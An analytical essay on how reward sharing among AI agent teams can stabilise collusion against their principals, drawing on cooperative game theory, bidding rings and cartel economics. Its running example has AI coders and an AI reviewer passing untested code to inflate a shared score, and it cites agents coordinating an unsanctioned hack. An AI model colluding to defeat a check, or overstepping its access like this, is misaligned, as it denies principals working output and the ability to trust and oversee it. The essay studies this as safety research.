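# When stable reward sharing among AI agents also stabilizes collusion against their overseers

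## What do stable reward sharing and collusion mean?

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how groups divide what their members earn together. Much of it concerns which divisions give no member or subgroup a reason to leave. Cartels face the same problem. Firms that agree to keep prices high, or bidders who agree not to bid against each other, earn more together than apart, but they must share the proceeds in a way that keeps everyone in the agreement. The problem now applies to AI systems too, because developers run them in teams and often reward the team as a whole. A way of sharing reward that holds a useful team together might also hold together a team that cheats the people it works for.

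Suppose a software company assigns three AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks step by step, to write a working program. Two of them write code and the third reviews it. The company is the principal, meaning the person or organization the agents work for and whose interests their reward should serve. An overseer checks the work on the principal's behalf, and can be a human engineer, a program that runs tests, or another AI system. In this team, the AI reviewer does part of the overseer's job but also shares the team's reward, which is convenient for the company but an obvious weakness in the oversight.

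The company scores the finished program and divides the score among the three agents. During training, such a score is a number that a learning algorithm uses to make the behaviour that preceded it more or less likely. In deployment, the reward could be money, computing time or the next job. The mathematics requires only that reward is a quantity agents can split in any proportion, and that what any group of them can earn together does not depend on what the others do.

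### Dividing what a team earns

A coalition is any subset of the agents that acts together, and the grand coalition includes all of them. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the total reward its members can secure together. Suppose there are three agents, and each earns 10 alone, any pair earns a total of 30, and all three earn a total of 60. How should they divide the 60?

The core is the set of ways to divide the reward so that no coalition could get more by leaving. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) gives the two standard conditions: the payments add up to the value of the grand coalition, and the members of each coalition S together receive at least v(S). An equal split of 20 each meets both conditions, since a single agent gets 20 and could get only 10 alone, and a pair gets 40 and could get only 30 by leaving.

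The core also contains every other division of the 60 that gives each agent between 10 and 30. An agent can earn 10 alone, so it would do better to leave if it were given less. If one agent took 31, the other two would have 29 left and could do better by leaving together to earn 30. So 10, 20 and 30 is a stable division too, though the agent that gets 10 would lose nothing by leaving.

The core is the set of divisions that would hold, and it usually contains many. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a single division that gives each agent its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. Three agents can join in six orders. The first to join adds 10, the second adds 20 (from 10 to 30) and the third adds 30 (from 30 to 60). Each agent occupies each position in two of the six orders, so each gets (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 20. In this game, that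 equal split is in the core.

That is not luck. The contributions rise from 10 to 20 to 30 as the group grows, and a game with this property is convex. Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, a university lecture, writes the condition as

v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ≤ v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D)

for every coalition C inside a larger coalition D and every agent i outside both. In words, an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Convex games always have a non-empty core, and, as *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) notes, the Shapley value lies in it. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, was more exact about where: at the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points. The example makes this easy to see. Its core is a hexagon whose six corners are the six ways of assigning 10, 20 and 30 to the three agents. Each corner pays the agents exactly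 what they would add in one order of joining, and the average of the corners is 20 each.

David Schmeidler's nucleolus, introduced in 1969, chooses a division by comparing coalitions' complaints. A coalition's complaint is what it could earn on its own minus what it receives, so a negative complaint means the coalition is better off staying. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Under the equal split, a single agent's complaint is 10 − 20 = −10 and a pair's is 30 − 40 = −10. Any other division would pay some agent less than 20 and raise that agent's complaint above −10, so the equal split is also the nucleolus.

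The Shapley value and the nucleolus agree here because the three agents are interchangeable. They differ if nothing ships without the reviewer but either coder can do all the writing. The reviewer and one coder then earn 60, all three together also earn 60, and every other coalition earns nothing. The reviewer adds 60 unless it joins first, so its Shapley value is 40, and each coder's is 10. But this gives the reviewer and one coder 50 between them, and they could get 60 by dropping the other coder. The only division in the core gives the reviewer all 60, and the nucleolus is the same. So a rule that credits every agent's contribution can be unstable, and a stable division can seem harsh because it leaves the coders with nothing.

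Suppose the agents are again interchangeable, but any pair can earn the full 60, perhaps because the job has become easy enough that a third agent adds nothing. Single agents still earn 10. With an equal split, two agents get 40 between them, so they leave and take 30 each. The excluded agent can then offer one of them 35 and keep 25. The agent left out of that deal can make its own offer, and so on without end. No division can stop this, because the core requires each of the three pairs to receive at least 60, which adds up to 180. Every agent belongs to two pairs, so the three payments must total at least 90, but only 60 is available, so the core is empty.

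The Shapley value is still 20 each in this game (the contributions are now 10, 50 and 0). The nucleolus also gives 20 each, which leaves every pair 20 short of what it could earn on its own. Both rules always produce a division, even when no division is stable.

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found a general test for whether the core is empty. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* explains it by giving each agent one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it could belong to. A coalition runs only while all its members are giving it their time, and it earns its value in proportion to how long it runs. The core is non-empty if and only if no way of dividing the agents' time earns more than the grand coalition does working full time. Mathematicians call a game that meets this condition balanced.

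In the original example, three agents who each work alone earn 30. A pair working full time beside a lone third agent earns 30 + 10 = 40. If each agent spends half its time with each of the other two, three pairs run half the time and earn 3 × ½ × 30 = 45. Every other timetable is a blend of these and of the grand coalition, so nothing beats 60 and the core is non-empty. When pairs earn 60, the half-time timetable brings in 3 × ½ × 60 = 90, the same 90 that the payments could not reach. (A full-time pair beside a lone agent already earns 70. Setting solo earnings to zero would remove that problem and leave the 90 in place.)

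The equal split gives every pair 40, so the core is non-empty as long as pairs can earn no more than 40. The game stops being convex once pairs earn more than 35, because the third agent then adds less than the second did. Convex games are always stable, but a team whose pairs earn more than 35 and at most 40 is stable even though its game is not convex.

### What counts as collusion

Suppose the two coders submit code they never tested, the reviewer approves it anyway, and the score rises for all three. The company gets a program that breaks. Most people would call this collusion, but for different reasons, which lead them to disagree about other cases.

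*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) makes the most formal attempt to define collusion for AI, and also tests three interventions against it. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), Foxabbott and colleagues started from the common idea that collusion combines a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. They then dropped secrecy and intention, on the grounds that the harm is the same without them and that artificial systems may not have intentions at all. The resulting definition compares two joint policies, π and π′, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if at least two colluders expect a higher return under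 π′ and at least one victim expects a lower one. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone.

Anyone who knows the returns can check whether this definition is met, without guessing what a model intended. For similar reasons, *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the weak form in its experiments with language-model agents, defining collusion by realised returns.

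The definition is also too broad. If two coders find a better method and win work from a rival team, their returns rise and the rivals' fall, so honest competition counts as weak collusion. The result also depends on the baseline, because a reviewer that has always approved everything is not collusive relative to its own past. And the victims must be players in the game. The company in the example is not one of the three agents, so its loss is not counted unless somebody adds it to the model as a fourth player with its own return.

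Rose and colleagues object on other grounds. They doubt that language models have coherent utilities, and argue that harm to outsiders matters whether or not the agents gain. They also note that an agent may collude at one moment and be a victim the next. The doubt about utilities has less force where reward is a number the principal assigns, as in training. The point about outsiders seems right. They define collusion as two or more agents communicating and then taking actions that an outside party judges harmful. Communication includes sending messages through intermediaries and observing what others did before. They would have preferred to require that the harm would not have happened without the communication, but investigators cannot always rerun events to check, so they require only that the communication and the harm be correlated.

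Economists tend to define collusion by comparison with competition. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) likewise defines it as agents sustaining payoffs above those of the Nash equilibrium while a third party's welfare falls below its level in that equilibrium. The formal version also requires that threats to punish any agent that deviates sustain the arrangement. This definition does count the outsider's loss, which suits price-fixing, but it fits the coding team less well. When all three agents share one score, approving untested code may already be an equilibrium, since no agent gains by deviating. In that case, the agents don't meet the definition, because they need no threats and their payoffs don't exceed the equilibrium level, yet the company is just as badly served.

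Others keep the dictionary sense of collusion, a secret agreement. Unlike the payoff definitions, this separates a reviewer that tells the coders it will report their untested code, and so cooperates openly with the company, from one that quietly lets the code through, and so colludes with the coders against the company. Secrecy also matters because, while humans can switch agents off, the most dangerous coordination among agents would have to be hidden. But open coordination can do harm too. OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform, on what *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) calls a "shared unsanctioned message board". Under the secrecy test, most of them would not count as colluding, because they seldom seemed to be hiding from humans. The test also counts some harmless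 agreements as collusion. If two coders privately agree on who writes which file, their agreement is secret but does the company no harm.

The broadest usage drops all these conditions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists and call AI collusion the problem of "unwanted cooperation" between AI systems. *Collusion*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's description of research it would like to fund, uses the phrase "undesired cooperation". This usage covers two cases that narrower definitions miss. Agents might coordinate without exchanging a message because their decisions share a common cause, most obviously if they are copies of one model. Agents might also have no competing interests to overcome. Hammond and colleagues explicitly include agents whose interests are complementary but who are jointly misaligned, meaning that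 together they pursue something their developers did not want. The three agents with one score fit that description closely.

Whether cooperation is "unwanted" depends on whose wants count, and some writers on AI safety conclude that collusion is only cooperation that someone dislikes. The best argument for this is that the roles can be swapped. Suppose a monitor catches an AI agent breaking into a data centre and reports it to human staff, who shut the agent down. If the agent's return counts, the agent is the victim, and the monitor and staff have benefited at its expense. The pattern of cooperation alone doesn't show that the humans are in the right. And if developers train agents to work together on large coding tasks, they can't expect the agents to coordinate only for approved uses when unapproved uses have the same structure.

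The argument shows that collusion cannot be recognised from the form of the cooperation alone, but the word still means more than cooperation that someone dislikes. The company may dislike how long the coders spend consulting each other, or that a reviewer works with one coder to expose the other's mistakes. Neither is collusion, because both serve the job that the company set. In both the untested code case and a price-fixing ring, somebody set up an arrangement to get something from the agents' separate efforts, such as a check on the code or a competitive price, and the agents' cooperation destroyed that benefit.

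From here on, collusion means cooperation among agents that defeats the purpose for which the principal set them to work. The principal need not be a player in the game, and the agents need not hide anything or have started out as rivals. *Colosseum* (2026) takes a similar approach when it audits collusion within cooperative teams, where some members can work against the joint objective. Our definition requires someone to state the purpose, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise, people can call cooperation collusion just because they dislike how it turned out. The definition also doesn't imply that collusion is wrong. Agents that jointly refuse a principal's order to commit fraud are colluding in this sense, even though their refusal may be welcome.

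Tying the definition to the purpose also separates measured reward, which is the score the company gives the agents, from real value, which is what the program is worth to the company. The word "earnings" could mean either. Suppose the team scores 60, but the program is worth only 35, and the other 25 comes from the reviewer approving code that nobody tested. That 25 is the collusion gain, the part of measured reward that agents obtain together without creating value for the principal.

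The core's conditions depend only on measured reward, which is 10 for a single agent, 30 for a pair and 60 for the full team. If single agents and pairs can still score what they scored before, the dishonest team has the same core as an honest one, and 20 each is still both the Shapley value and the nucleolus. Whether a division is stable therefore does not depend on whether the team earned the reward honestly.

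## When can colluders divide their gains so that none of them wants to leave?

Bidders who rig an auction have to divide their gains, just as an honest team does. Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key (2011), in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions*, model the rigging as a cooperative game, which they call the collusion game. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the most its members can earn in total by coordinating their bids while everyone else bids honestly. Members can make side payments to each other afterwards, so they can divide v(S) however they like.

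### Bidding rings

The auction they study is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. Each bidder states what the goods are worth to it, and the seller allocates them to maximize the total stated value. Each winner pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the other bidders. With a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so a bidder acting alone can do no better than state its true value, although a group of bidders can do better by coordinating their bids.

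Suppose a seller has two identical items. A and B each value one item at 10, C values one at 4, and nobody wants a second. If all three bid honestly, A and B win. C would have won an item if either of them had stayed away, so each pays 4 and gains 6. C gains nothing. So v(A) = v(B) = 6 and v(C) = 0, and the seller collects 8.

If A and C collude, C bids nothing. A then deprives no other bidder of an item, so A gets its item for free and v(AC) = 10. By the same reasoning, v(BC) = 10. A and B can also collude without C. A offers 10 for each of the two items, B bids nothing, and A passes one item to B after the auction. If A and B bid separately, each pays 4 for keeping C out, but a single bidder who takes both items pays the 4 only once, so v(AB) = 20 − 4 = 16. If all three collude, C bids nothing, the seller gets nothing and v(ABC) = 20.

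A adds 6 if it joins first, which happens in two of the six orders, and 10 otherwise, so its Shapley value is (2 × 6 + 4 × 10)/6 = 8.67. B's is the same. C adds nothing if it joins first and 4 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 2.67. To divide the gains this way, A and B take the items for free and pay C 2.67 between them to bid nothing.

No agent or pair of agents could get more by leaving. A gets 8.67 and could get 6 alone, while C gets 2.67 and could get nothing alone. A and B together get 17.33 and could get 16 without C. A and C together get 11.33 and could get 10 without B, and the same figures apply to B and C without A. The payments add up to 20, so the split is in the core.

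Honest bidding would have given the three bidders 12 in total. The other 8 comes entirely from the seller, because the items still go to the bidders who value them most and the ring creates no new value. The Shapley value divides this collusion gain equally, at 2.67 each, so C gets a third of it even though it could never have won an item.

This stability is not an accident of the numbers. Bachrach and colleagues show that the collusion game is convex whenever marginal valuations diminish, meaning that each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. A short derivation shows why. Let N be the set of all bidders, and W(S) the highest total value the items could have if only the bidders in S took part. With diminishing valuations, the best a ring can do is bid through one member, as A and B did. The ring then pays for the loss that it causes outsiders as a group, which leaves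 it with

v(S) = W(N) − W(N∖S).

In the example, W(N) is 20 and C alone could get 4 from the items, so v(AB) is 16. A bidder i that joins ring S adds W(N∖S) − W(N∖(S ∪ {i})) to the ring, which is the value i would add to an auction held only among the bidders outside S. As the ring grows, fewer bidders remain outside, and a bidder adds more value to an auction when it has fewer competitors. Each newcomer's contribution therefore rises with the size of the ring it joins, so the game is convex and its Shapley value is in the core.

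The analysis assumes that colluders know each other's valuations. Real bidders usually don't, so a ring needs a way to find out who should get the item and how much to pay the rest. Many rings use a second, private auction called a knockout. One member buys the item at the public sale, then the members bid for it among themselves and share the money raised. Graham, Marshall and Richard (1990) studied rings at English auctions, where the price rises openly until one bidder remains, in *Differential Payments within a Bidder Coalition and the Shapley Value*. When members differ enough in what they would pay, rings form inside rings and hold a knockout at each level. In many settings, members' expected payments from these nested knockouts equal their Shapley values.

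A series of auctions can produce an average over orders of joining. Suppose A values an item at 10, B at 7 and C at 4, and the three form a ring that buys it for almost nothing because there are no other bidders. A and B then form an inner ring and bid as one against C, who drops out at 4. The inner ring pays 4, which all three members share equally, at 1.33 each. A and B next hold their own knockout, in which B drops out at 7. They split the 3 by which this exceeds the inner ring's payment, at 1.50 each. C ends up with 1.33, B with 2.83 and A, who has the item, with 5.83. These are the Shapley values of the collusion game. Without the ring, A would have paid 7 at the public sale. Avoiding the first 4 requires both B and C to stay silent, so A shares that saving with both of them. Avoiding the other 3 requires only B's silence, so A shares it with B alone.

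Graham and colleagues also analyse the incentive problems of nested knockouts, one of which arises in this example. C gets a third of the price at which it drops out, so it has an incentive to keep bidding past 4, hoping that the inner ring will outbid it. If the inner ring doesn't, C has to buy the item for more than it wants to pay.

Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, found that rings of any size are viable and that each member's payoff rises with the size of the ring, which gives members a reason to expand it. In their model, the seller's best response is to set a reserve price, below which it will not sell.

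### Rings with no stable division

Sometimes colluders can gain a lot and still have no stable way to share the gains. Suppose a buyer needs a connection between two points in a network, and a different firm owns each link. In a VCG auction, the buyer chooses the route with the lowest total bid. It pays each firm on that route the firm's bid plus the extra amount that the cheapest route without its link would cost, according to the bids.

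Suppose one route has three links that cost 1 each, and the only other route costs 4. If every link bids its true cost, each link on the cheaper route is paid 1 + (4 − 3) = 2, for a profit of 1. A link that bids zero makes the whole route look cheaper, which raises the payment to every other link on it. If all three bid zero, the buyer pays each of them 4, or 12 in total, for a connection that costs 3 to provide. One link alone therefore earns a profit of 1, two colluders earn 4 together, and three earn 9. Each additional colluder adds more profit than the last (1, then 3, then 5), so the game is convex, and an equal split of 3 each is stable. Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam (2010), in *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions*, prove that the game is convex whenever all the colluders are on one route and the best alternative to that route uses none of their links.

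A ring that includes competing routes may have no stable way to divide its gains. In one of their examples, two firms own links that form a route costing 8, two others own links that form a route costing 12, and a fifth firm outside the ring owns a direct link costing 10. The cheap pair can bid zero, collect 10 per link and keep 20 − 8 = 12. If the cheap pair bids honestly, the expensive pair can bid zero, win the contract at 8 per link and keep 16 − 12 = 4. Together, the four firms can't earn more than 12, because the fifth firm's bid limits them to 10 per link and the buyer needs only two of their links. The two pairs can claim 16 between them, but there is only 12 to share, so the core is empty.

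The core is empty even without the dear pair's claim to 4. That claim is open to doubt because it depends on the cheap pair going back to honest bids after the ring breaks up, when the cheap pair could bid zero and win. Either owner of a cheap link can join the dear pair and bid so high that the buyer rejects the cheap route. The dear pair then bids zero and collects 10 per link, which leaves the three of them with 20 − 12 = 8. If the cheap pair takes all 12, as it can insist on doing, at least one of its members gets 6 or less. That member and the dear pair could make 8 together.

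Bachrach and colleagues suggest that an empty core can be a barrier to collusion, but in this example it gives the buyer little protection. The ring of four breaks up, yet the cheap pair can still collude on its own and charge 20 for a route that would have cost 12 under honest bidding. Colluders with a link on every route are even worse for the buyer, who cannot go around them. One can bid 100 so that another wins at a price of about 100, and only the buyer's budget limits what they can share.

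### What a leaver expects the others to do

In the two-item auction, v(A) = 6 only if B and C bid honestly after A leaves. They may not, because they can still make 10 together if C stays silent, compared with 6 if they both bid honestly. C's silence would also let A get its item for free without paying C anything. A could therefore count on 10 after leaving, and so could B. Under that expectation, the only stable division is 10 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C. The ring can stably pay C only if A and B each expect it to collapse without them.

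The theory of cartels has the same difficulty, because what a firm earns outside a cartel depends on what the others do next. Suppose three firms make the same product at zero cost, each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 3, the price is 3 and each earns 9. If they form a cartel, they produce 6 in total, the price is 6 and they have 36 to share.

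Economists label the possible expectations with Greek letters. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) surveys the results for any number of firms. With three firms and the figures above, its formulas give the following values.

| What leavers expect | One firm earns by leaving | Two firms earn by leaving | Stable divisions of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
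| Alpha and beta: the others flood the market to hurt them | 0 | 0 | Every division |
| Gamma: the others split up and compete | 9 | 16 | Any that gives each firm at least 9 |
| Lambda: as gamma, but the leavers set their output first | 12 | 18 | Only 12 each |
| Delta: the others stay together | 16 | 16 | None |

The alpha value is what leavers can guarantee themselves when they commit to an output before the others respond, while the beta value is what they can get when they choose after seeing the others' output. Both are zero in this market. The economist Jingang Zhao showed in 1999 that the alpha and beta cores of such markets are non-empty, but this is weak evidence that collusion is stable, because the remaining firms would have to drive the price to zero, and their own profits with it, just to punish the leaver. Any division of the gains is stable if leavers believe that threat.

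The gamma expectation is more plausible, at least for three firms. Once one firm has left, the other two earn 16 between them if they stay together and 18 if they split up, so they have no reason to stay together. The gamma game is also a good example of stability without convexity. The cartel of three is stable, even though the first firm to join adds 9, the second only 7, and the third 20.

This changes as the number of firms grows. In a cartel of six, an equal share of the 36 is 6. If one firm leaves and the other five stay together, the leaver earns 16 and the others get 3.2 each. That is less than 6, but more than the 2.9 each would get if all six competed. With six or more firms, a leaver therefore has some reason to expect the others to stay together, and it gains a lot if they do.

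In a model by the economist Francis Bloch, which Currarini and Marini describe, firms decide one after another which cartel to propose or join, and a cartel is final once it forms. The first firms to move stay out and leave the later ones to form the cartel. With ten firms, nine collude while one stays out and earns as much as the nine together.

A firm may not know how the others will regroup if it leaves. If one firm leaves a cartel of five, the other four can arrange themselves in 15 ways. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2012), in *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms*, let leavers assign probabilities to these arrangements, giving more weight to those that are more profitable for the remaining firms. They find that the core is non-empty if the market has enough firms, and that it grows as leavers put more weight on the others splitting into many groups, since a leaver earns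 less when it faces more competitors. A cartel can therefore become more stable without changing how it divides its profits, if its members come to expect that any departure would break it up.

Stability also depends on whether firms choose prices or quantities. Lardon (2017), in *On the Coalitional Stability of Monopoly Power*, compares the two under the gamma expectation, for firms that have equal costs and sell different varieties of a product. When the firms choose quantities, the core is never empty. With 25 firms or fewer, every division that is stable under quantity competition is also stable under price competition, and some others are stable only under price competition. Lardon concludes that collusion is easier when firms compete on price. This is because price competition is fiercer, so a firm that leaves the cartel can expect lower profits.

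The effect is modest. In Lardon's four-firm example, the cartel has 81 to share, or 20.25 each. A firm that leaves on its own earns 18.74 under price competition and 19.17 under quantity competition. Three firms that leave together earn 58.26 and 58.73, respectively. A price cartel can therefore pay a member anything from 18.74 to 22.74, while a quantity cartel can pay from 19.17 to 22.27. The wider range under price competition helps a cartel that has to pay a demanding member more, but it doesn't measure how likely the firms are to form a cartel.

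This comparison does not always hold with more than 25 firms. In an example with 50 firms, a group of 41 earns slightly more by leaving under price competition (305.4) than under quantity competition (302.4), so some divisions of the gains are stable only under quantity competition.

These results are for identical firms, but a cartel can also be stable when firms' costs differ. *Cartel formation in Cournot competition with asymmetric costs* (Abe, 2019) studies a market where firms choose quantities and one firm has lower costs than the others. If its cost advantage is moderate, the low-cost firm leads the formation of a cartel, and under a further condition the cartel is stable.

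A bigger limitation is that the core tests only an agreement that includes everybody. *Stability of multiple cartels in differentiated markets* (Khan and Peeters, 2025) studies a market where firms compete on price and several cartels can form. It finds that a market with no cartel is never stable, and that stable markets always contain several small cartels. An investigator who looked only for an industry-wide agreement could miss all of them.

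### Agreements that bind

All of this assumes that colluders keep their word. Bachrach and colleagues state this assumption, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that economists use cooperative games for cartels when firms can sign enforceable agreements. Lardon mentions one such cartel, California's Raisin Administrative Committee, which was created in 1949 under a federal farm law. But no court will enforce a secret agreement to rig bids.

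The core rules out gains from leaving a cartel openly, but not gains from staying and cheating. In the three-firm market, each member of the cartel produces 2 and earns 12. Under the gamma expectation, a firm that leaves would earn only 9, so it stays. But if it stays and secretly produces 4, the price falls from 6 to 4, and it earns 16 while each of the others earns 8. A division can therefore be well inside the core even though every member would rather cheat. Without a contract, something else must deter cheating, such as the prospect of losing future profits.

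Some bidding rings need less enforcement. In the two-item auction, C gains nothing by breaking its promise and bidding 4, because A and B would still outbid it. Graham and Marshall found the same in second-price and English auctions, where the ring's bidding strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But once A and B have their items for free, they have no reason to pay C its 2.67 unless a contract binds them or they will need C to hold back again. The three AI agents who share a score for untested code don't have this problem, because the company gives each of them its share.

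## What holds a cartel together when no contract can be enforced?

In the three-firm market, a cartel member that secretly raises its output from 2 to 4 earns 16 instead of 12 that round, but it may expect to meet the same rivals again. If the other two firms discover the extra output at the end of the round, abandon the cartel and compete from then on, the cheat gains 4 once but earns 9 instead of 12 in every later round.

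Whether cheating is worth it depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the risk that there will be no next round. A loyal member's profits are worth 12 + 12δ + 12δ² + … = 12/(1 − δ). A cheat's are worth 16 + 9δ/(1 − δ). Loyalty is at least as profitable if δ is at least 4/7 (about 0.57).

### How patient the members have to be

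The textbook version has n equal firms that set prices. The firm with the lowest price gets every customer, and firms that tie split them equally. Let π be the profit from the whole market at the monopoly price. If all the firms charge that price, each earns π/n per round. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost π, but only once, because from then on everyone charges cost and earns nothing. Loyalty is at least as good as cheating if

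(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π,

which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, use this threshold as their measure of how easy collusion is. It is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. A larger cartel is harder to hold together because each member's share is smaller, while the prize for undercutting stays the same.

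The profit π cancels out, so in this model a cartel's stability doesn't depend on how lucrative it is. It does depend heavily on how often the members meet. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's would value next week's profit at 0.998 of this week's. AI agents can interact much more often than once a week, so their δ could easily exceed the threshold, provided that the same agents keep meeting and remember what happened. If the developer starts fresh agents with no memory for each job, nobody can punish a cheat later and δ is effectively zero.

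Meeting the threshold only means that an agreement can last. Pricing at cost in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, and the model doesn't explain how they would settle on the more profitable equilibrium.

### Cheating that the others cannot see

So far we have assumed that the other members notice cheating after one round. If they take five rounds, the cheater collects π five times, and ten firms need a δ of about 0.98 instead of 0.90 to sustain collusion.

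Cartel members may also never be sure whether another member has cheated. George Stigler made this point in 1964, and Clarke (1983) explains that a firm that seems to be secretly cutting its price may be innocent, because bad luck in the market can produce the same figures. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel that polices itself under this uncertainty. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which may be low because demand is weak or because someone produced too much. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete for a while before restricting output again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak, because cheating would be profitable if members never responded to a low price.

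This uncertainty makes collusion harder to sustain in the price-setting model. Suppose that each round has a 5% chance of no customers, and that a firm with no sales can't tell whether it was undercut. If any such round ends the cartel for good, members expect less future profit even if they all stay loyal, and the condition becomes 0.95δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Ten firms then need a δ of about 0.95. With a 10% chance of no customers, no δ below 1 is high enough for them.

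Real cartels have found ways to avoid price wars. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied the setting Stigler had described, where prices are secret but everyone can see how much each firm sells. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) covers cartels whose members couldn't see each other's sales either. In the early 1990s, the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, set sales quotas, which for 1992 ranged from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 for Ajinomoto. According to the 2011 paper, the members reported their sales every month to an Ajinomoto manager, who compiled a scorecard. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs. The citric acid cartel of the same years worked in much the same way, with Swiss auditors to check the reports. At a meeting in November 1991, its members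 calculated that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland.

These purchases were disguised side payments that moved profit from firms that had sold too much to firms that had sold too little. They raised no suspicion because producers in these industries often bought from each other. Side payments between cartel members date back at least to the International Steel Agreement of 1926, under which a country paid a fine of $4 for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

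Harrington and Skrzypacz show how such payments support a high price. In their model, a firm pays an amount z for each unit it reports selling, and the other members split the payment. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays z instead of receiving z/(n − 1), so the sale costs it nz/(n − 1) more, or 5 if there are five firms and z is 4. Each firm then sets the price it would choose in ordinary competition if each unit cost it 5 more. No firm wants to undercut that price, so the cartel doesn't have to detect price cuts.

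The cartel does have to worry about false reports, because a firm that hides a sale saves z. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors, and Cheil later said that it had given the others misleading figures. In the model, the members deter this by making the cartel more likely to break up when total reported sales are low. Weak demand also lowers sales, so demand must not vary too much. In the simplest case, with n firms, average demand must exceed 1 − 1/n of the highest possible demand, which is 80% for five firms. Harrington and Skrzypacz think that many commodity markets meet this condition, because most swings in demand for such goods are predictable.

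Sugaya and Wolitzky point out in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that some recent cartels tried to keep members' prices and sales private. They show that this secrecy can be best for cartels that divide a market into territories, because a firm that knows exactly what its rivals are doing can work out a more profitable way to cheat.

### What happens when members pool their earnings

The lysine payments made each firm earn less from its own sales and more from its rivals' sales. A reward pool has the same effect on all of its members' earnings. Suppose n agents each put a fraction a of their earnings into a pool, which is then divided equally among them. Each agent keeps 1 − a of its own earnings and receives a/n of the group's total earnings.

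While the agents collude, pooling changes nothing. Each earns π/n, puts in aπ/n and gets the same amount back. A cheat takes the whole market and earns π, but it now keeps only

(1 − a)π + aπ/n = π(n − a(n − 1))/n.

Loyalty is at least as good if (π/n)/(1 − δ) is no less than this amount, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(n − a(n − 1)).

With ten agents, the threshold for δ is 0.90 when they pool nothing, 0.82 when they pool half their earnings and 0.47 when they pool 90%. The formula is the earlier one with n replaced by n − a(n − 1), so ten agents that pool half are as hard to hold together as 5.5 agents that pool nothing, and ten that pool 90% are as hard to hold together as 1.9. A hundred agents that pool 90% still need a δ of 0.91, because a defector keeps a tenth of the whole market's earnings for itself, far more than the hundredth it gets by colluding.

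When a is 1, the threshold is zero. An agent that cheats gains nothing even in the round when it cheats, so the agents need no patience, monitoring or threats. The three coding agents that share a single score are in this case.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what any real group would do. They assume that the agents are equal, set prices, notice cheating after one round, and put any gains from cheating into the pool. Pooling doesn't restrain a firm that hides its sales, as Ajinomoto did, because the firm keeps the whole gain. Hiding gains may be harder for an AI agent whose principal measures and gives out its reward.

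Economists have studied the same mechanism in firms that own shares in their rivals. Such shares are passive when they give a firm part of the rival's profit but no say in how the rival is run. Gilo and colleagues give several examples, including Gillette, which bought 22.9% of the non-voting stock of Wilkinson Sword, a rival razor-blade maker, and General Motors, which controlled National Car Rental while passively holding a quarter of Avis. Their general formula covers owners who each control one firm and hold passive shares in the others. If every owner holds 1 − a + a/n of its own firm and a/n of each rival, the formula reduces to the pooling threshold above.

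They also work through a case in which two firms own a quarter of each other and the owner who controls each firm holds the rest. With a profit of 100 to share, each owner gets 50 under collusion. An owner whose firm cheats gets 80, more than a 75% stake would suggest, because part of the profit that goes to the rival flows back. This cross-ownership lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.375. Two agents would reach the same threshold by pooling 40% of their earnings.

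In Gilo and colleagues' price-setting model, a larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder, but it makes collusion easier only if every firm has a stake in at least one other. A firm with no such stake gains as much from cheating as before. So if nine of ten agents pool 90% of their earnings and the tenth pools nothing, the tenth still needs a δ of at least 0.90 to cooperate, and so the cartel does too. Gilo and colleagues add that tying managers' pay to rivals' profits could have the same effect as shareholdings, which is a closer parallel to a reward rule for AI agents.

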